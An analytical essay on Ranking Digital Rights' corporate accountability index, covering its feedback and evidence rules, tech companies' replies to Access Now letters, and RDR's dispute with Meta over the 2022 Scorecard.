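Neither RDR's description of the procedure nor its *Phase 1 Pilot Study* (2015), the report on the trial run, gives an example of a score that changed after feedback, so it is hard to tell how often objections succeed. The procedure is best suited to cases where researchers missed a document. If a company learns from its initial results that it never published something, it can't fix the omission once the cut-off date has passed.

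The pilot covered 12 companies, which RDR did not name. The seven highest scorers all gave RDR substantive information at the feedback stage, in writing, on a call or both. This could mean that talking to RDR raises a company's score. RDR's explanation was that companies willing to talk are more capable of discussing human rights with outsiders and more comfortable doing so, and such companies would probably publish more anyway.

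### Why confidential evidence doesn't count

During the pilot, some companies gave RDR non-public information that they expected to raise their scores. RDR did not count anything it could not verify from public sources. It reasoned that users, investors and campaigners can do little to hold a company to account for something they can't find.

RDR applied this rule strictly. One company had passed an assessment by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which verified, among other things, that the company carried out human rights impact assessments. GNI published this on its website, where anyone could read it, but RDR gave the company no credit on that indicator because the company had not published it on its own site.

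The rule is easier to defend when the evidence really is confidential. If RDR accepted such evidence, a company with a persuasive human rights team could raise its score through a phone call. RDR also worried in 2015 that confidential evidence would favour North American and European companies, because they tended to be more comfortable talking to researchers about these subjects. The worry was reasonable. Ranking Digital Rights' *The Radar* (2022) reports that nearly all the ranked platforms had agreed to speak with RDR in recent years, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had not.

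Companies can score poorly despite good practices if they can't or won't describe those practices in public. Some companies in the pilot indicated that they had independent security audits but had published nothing about them. The lowest scorer, a telecom with 1.47 points out of 100, told RDR that it had identified the countries where its operations needed human rights due diligence (checks for possible harm to people's rights) but did not want to publish the details.

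An independent assessor can get round this by examining confidential evidence and publishing a conclusion. RDR now seems more willing to rely on GNI for such assessments than it was in the pilot. In the 2026 telecom edition, RDR found that Vodafone's departure from GNI had weakened the company's transparency about due diligence on government laws and regulations, which suggests that membership had previously helped Vodafone earn credit.

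Companies can also object to RDR's questions, and the questions may matter more to them in the long run than any single score. Ranking Digital Rights (2016) planned to ask all the companies it had ranked the year before for their views on a revised method. RDR also opened the 2020 draft to public comment (Rydzak, 2020, *Ranking Digital Rights calls for input on draft 2020 Corporate Accountability Index*).

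The pilot had already drawn many complaints. Some companies thought that RDR's checklists did not capture how fully they explained their handling of government requests. Telecoms argued that governments, not companies, should disclose some of the information about data requests. Some companies said it was impractical to publish which countries' laws applied to users' data in storage or in transit, and revealing the location of data might also help governments that wanted access to it. None of RDR's current privacy indicators covers the location of data, though the companies' objections may not have been the reason. RDR kept its questions about private requests, although some telecoms had said they did not receive or respond to any. Those telecoms had not said so in public documents, and RDR was unsure how much it should expect companies to publish about what they don't do.

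### Replies to Access Now

The digital rights group Access Now has written to the ranked companies after several editions of the rankings, asking each for a public response and at least one specific improvement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, contacts companies that haven't answered and publishes the replies. The table shows how many companies had replied publicly. The 2019 figure, from Access Now's *Stepping up to the challenge*, is as of March 2020, about five months after the letters went out.

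| Edition | Companies contacted | Public replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | 12 |
| 2019 | 24 | 10 |
| 2020 | 26 | 12 |
| 2022 | 14 | 7 |

Axiata, Kakao, Mail.ru, MTN, Orange and Vodafone were the first companies to reply after the 2015 edition, during the season of annual shareholder meetings, according to Access Now's *Tech titans respond to demands to improve transparency*. AT&T, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo replied later. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists América Móvil, Bharti Airtel, Etisalat and Tencent as not responding.

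Many of the replies described improvements. Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies Respond to RDR’s 2015 Corporate Accountability Index* quotes Kakao as promising to put its commitments on freedom of expression on the same level as those on privacy. Microsoft said it was already working on its process for human rights complaints. After RDR pointed out that companies disclosed little about how they enforced their own rules, Twitter added some figures on its enforcement to its February 2016 transparency report.

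These replies are weaker evidence of RDR's influence than they may look. Facebook's list of improvements included default end-to-end encryption in WhatsApp, but that was a large engineering project, and a ranking published only months earlier is unlikely to have prompted it. AT&T said it was assessing the human rights impact of its newly acquired Mexican business, but RDR had criticised it for not assessing its American operations. Google said only that it had used the findings "to guide internal discussions". RDR's account quotes no objections to the scores, but RDR chose the quotations, and Access Now had asked for improvements rather than rebuttals.

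Yahoo had already responded in November 2015, in the LSE Media Policy Project's round-up. Nicole Karlebach, its senior legal counsel for business and human rights, welcomed the Index as an opportunity for dialogue and noted that RDR doesn't "profess to have all the answers". Yahoo later told Access Now that it was "actively studying" the results. It had ranked second, so it had little reason to dispute them, and it didn't promise any specific change in either response.

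Companies became less willing to reply over time. In May 2021 Oribhabor (2021), a policy analyst at Access Now, asked Facebook to answer by 1 June to show that it was "serious about upholding freedom of expression and privacy". Facebook did not reply. Only Verizon Media (which then owned Yahoo), Kakao and Vodafone met the deadline, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now and Ranking Digital Rights ask 26 ICT companies* (2021). Another nine answered later, while Apple discussed the letter but sent no formal response. The ranking's growth since 2015 doesn't fully explain the lower response rate. Of the 16 companies in the first edition, 12 replied in 2016 and nine in 2021, counting Verizon Media as Yahoo. Google, Facebook, Mail.ru and Axiata replied only in 2016, and América Móvil only in 2021.

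In 2022 Amazon, Kakao, Meta, Microsoft, VK and Yahoo replied to Access Now, and Samsung replied after a reminder from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most replies seem to have avoided argument. *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies* (Oribhabor, 2022) reports that Yahoo and Kakao described how they handle human rights internally, Microsoft outlined its policies, and VK briefly pointed to its existing reports. Only Meta questioned RDR's standards and findings, according to the Resource Centre's *Access Now & Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements* (2022).

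The other 13 companies did not necessarily accept their scores. Google, Apple, Twitter and Yandex sent no public reply that year, but none was among the three platforms that RDR described as refusing to talk. They may have objected in private, where a company can argue about a score without drawing attention to it.

### Meta's four objections

When Access Now asked Meta to be more open about government censorship demands, particularly on WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta's reply raised four objections to the 2022 Scorecard. RDR answered them that September in *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try*. It quotes short phrases from Meta's letter and paraphrases the rest, which may make Meta's case look weaker than it was.

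Meta first argued that goals should be ambitious but that "at least some of these" should be attainable. RDR summarised this as a claim that its standards are unattainable, which is stronger than the words it quotes. Some of the standards clearly are attainable, because Meta had earned 46 points. RDR replied that all of its standards are attainable if a company's leaders devote enough time and willpower. It pointed out that in 2015 no ranked company published any data on the content and accounts it restricted for breaking its own rules. By 2022, companies that published no such data were becoming the exception.

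This is good evidence that companies can come to meet a standard that none of them met before, but it does not show that a single company could meet all the standards. If Company A scores 100 on one indicator and 0 on another, and Company B does the reverse, each standard has been met, but both companies average 50. Real companies have not come close to a full score, not even Telefónica, which in 2026 led the telecom ranking for the fourth time in a row (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026).

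RDR thinks low totals reflect a lack of effort, which may be true if one company could easily combine its strengths with another's. But willpower isn't enough to meet some standards. American law, for example, bans companies from publishing exact numbers of national security demands. RDR also wants companies to turn off targeted advertising by default. Meta could do this, but RDR itself says that its business relies almost entirely on such advertising. RDR may still be right to ask for the change, but making it would take much more than time and willpower.

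Meta's objection applies more strongly to the way RDR presents its results. In 2022 RDR announced that, for the sixth year in a row, no platform had earned a "passing grade", but it did not say what the pass mark was. Google had scored 65 in the first of those editions, when MacKinnon said that "nearly everyone failed". Readers could easily think that a company with a failing grade had done worse than others that passed, although no platform had ever passed.

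Meta's second objection was that the Scorecard left out "communicating insights and actions from human rights due diligence" to the people affected. RDR conceded that its indicators on impact assessments focus on procedure rather than simply on publishing results. The indicators measure whether a company systematically assesses the risks of government regulation, its own rule enforcement, targeted advertising, algorithms and zero-rating (letting customers use certain services without using up their data allowance).

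In 2019 Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to study the human rights effects of extending end-to-end encryption across its messaging services. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of Meta’s Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022) appeared in full, along with a summary. Meta (2022) published a response to the recommendations, and BSR understood that the company intended to carry out most of them. In its reply, RDR credited Meta with "several abbreviated country-level assessments" and said that outside experts had guided the company's work on encryption, but did not mention that the full encryption study was public.

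RDR had a good answer on the gaps in what Meta published. The company had been less open about targeted advertising and algorithms, and human rights groups complained that its first human rights report, published in July 2022, shared too little from its assessment of India, which was meant to examine Meta's role in spreading hate speech and incitement to violence. RDR's *Meta's First Human Rights Report* (2022) also criticised the report. If RDR gave points simply for publishing results, companies could publish only the assessments that suited them. Even so, it is odd that an index of disclosure gives no separate credit for findings that users can read.

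The omission probably did Meta little harm in 2022. The cut-off date was 1 November 2021, so the encryption study and the human rights report would have come too late to count. Ranking Digital Rights also reported that Meta tied with Microsoft for first place in governance, the category that includes impact assessments.

The dispute over artificial intelligence is almost entirely about wording. Meta said its human rights policy "clearly specifies" how human rights principles guide its AI research, and asked why RDR had indicated in the Scorecard that Meta made no commitment. RDR replied that it had given partial credit for an implied commitment. In the policy, Meta said that human rights "guide" its work and that it recognised the importance of the OECD's international guidelines on AI, but RDR wanted an explicit commitment.

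RDR's reading is fair, because a company can be guided by a principle and still put other considerations first, whereas a commitment gives outsiders something firmer to hold it to. Full credit on this element would have added only about 0.3 points to Meta's total, though, and Meta could have gained them by changing a verb. Critics have this weakness in mind when they object that careful drafting can raise a score. But if Meta avoided the word "commit" on purpose, RDR was right to notice.

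Finally, Meta asked why private messaging services, including encrypted ones, had to meet the same transparency criteria as social media. RDR pointed out that Messenger was not yet an encrypted service and that Meta monitored conversations on it. Police in American states where abortion was illegal had obtained Messenger chats that led to criminal charges, so users had good reason to want to know about government demands. These arguments were strong in 2022, but the one about encryption is now much weaker because Meta has made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger.

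RDR said it wanted companies to be as transparent as possible about automated filtering, account restrictions and other enforcement on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. This is reasonable for account bans, which a company can count without reading messages, but it is harder to see how a company could report on the content of messages it can't read. RDR can mark an element as not applicable, but its reply did not say which elements it would leave out for encrypted services, so it only partly answered Meta's question.

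RDR stood by all its results, but it welcomed two plans in the letter from Meta, the only company that publicly challenged its standards in 2022. Meta said it would publish data on content that governments had reported for breaking Meta's rules, and would start telling users when it removed their content for allegedly breaking the law. RDR had long asked for both in its indicators.
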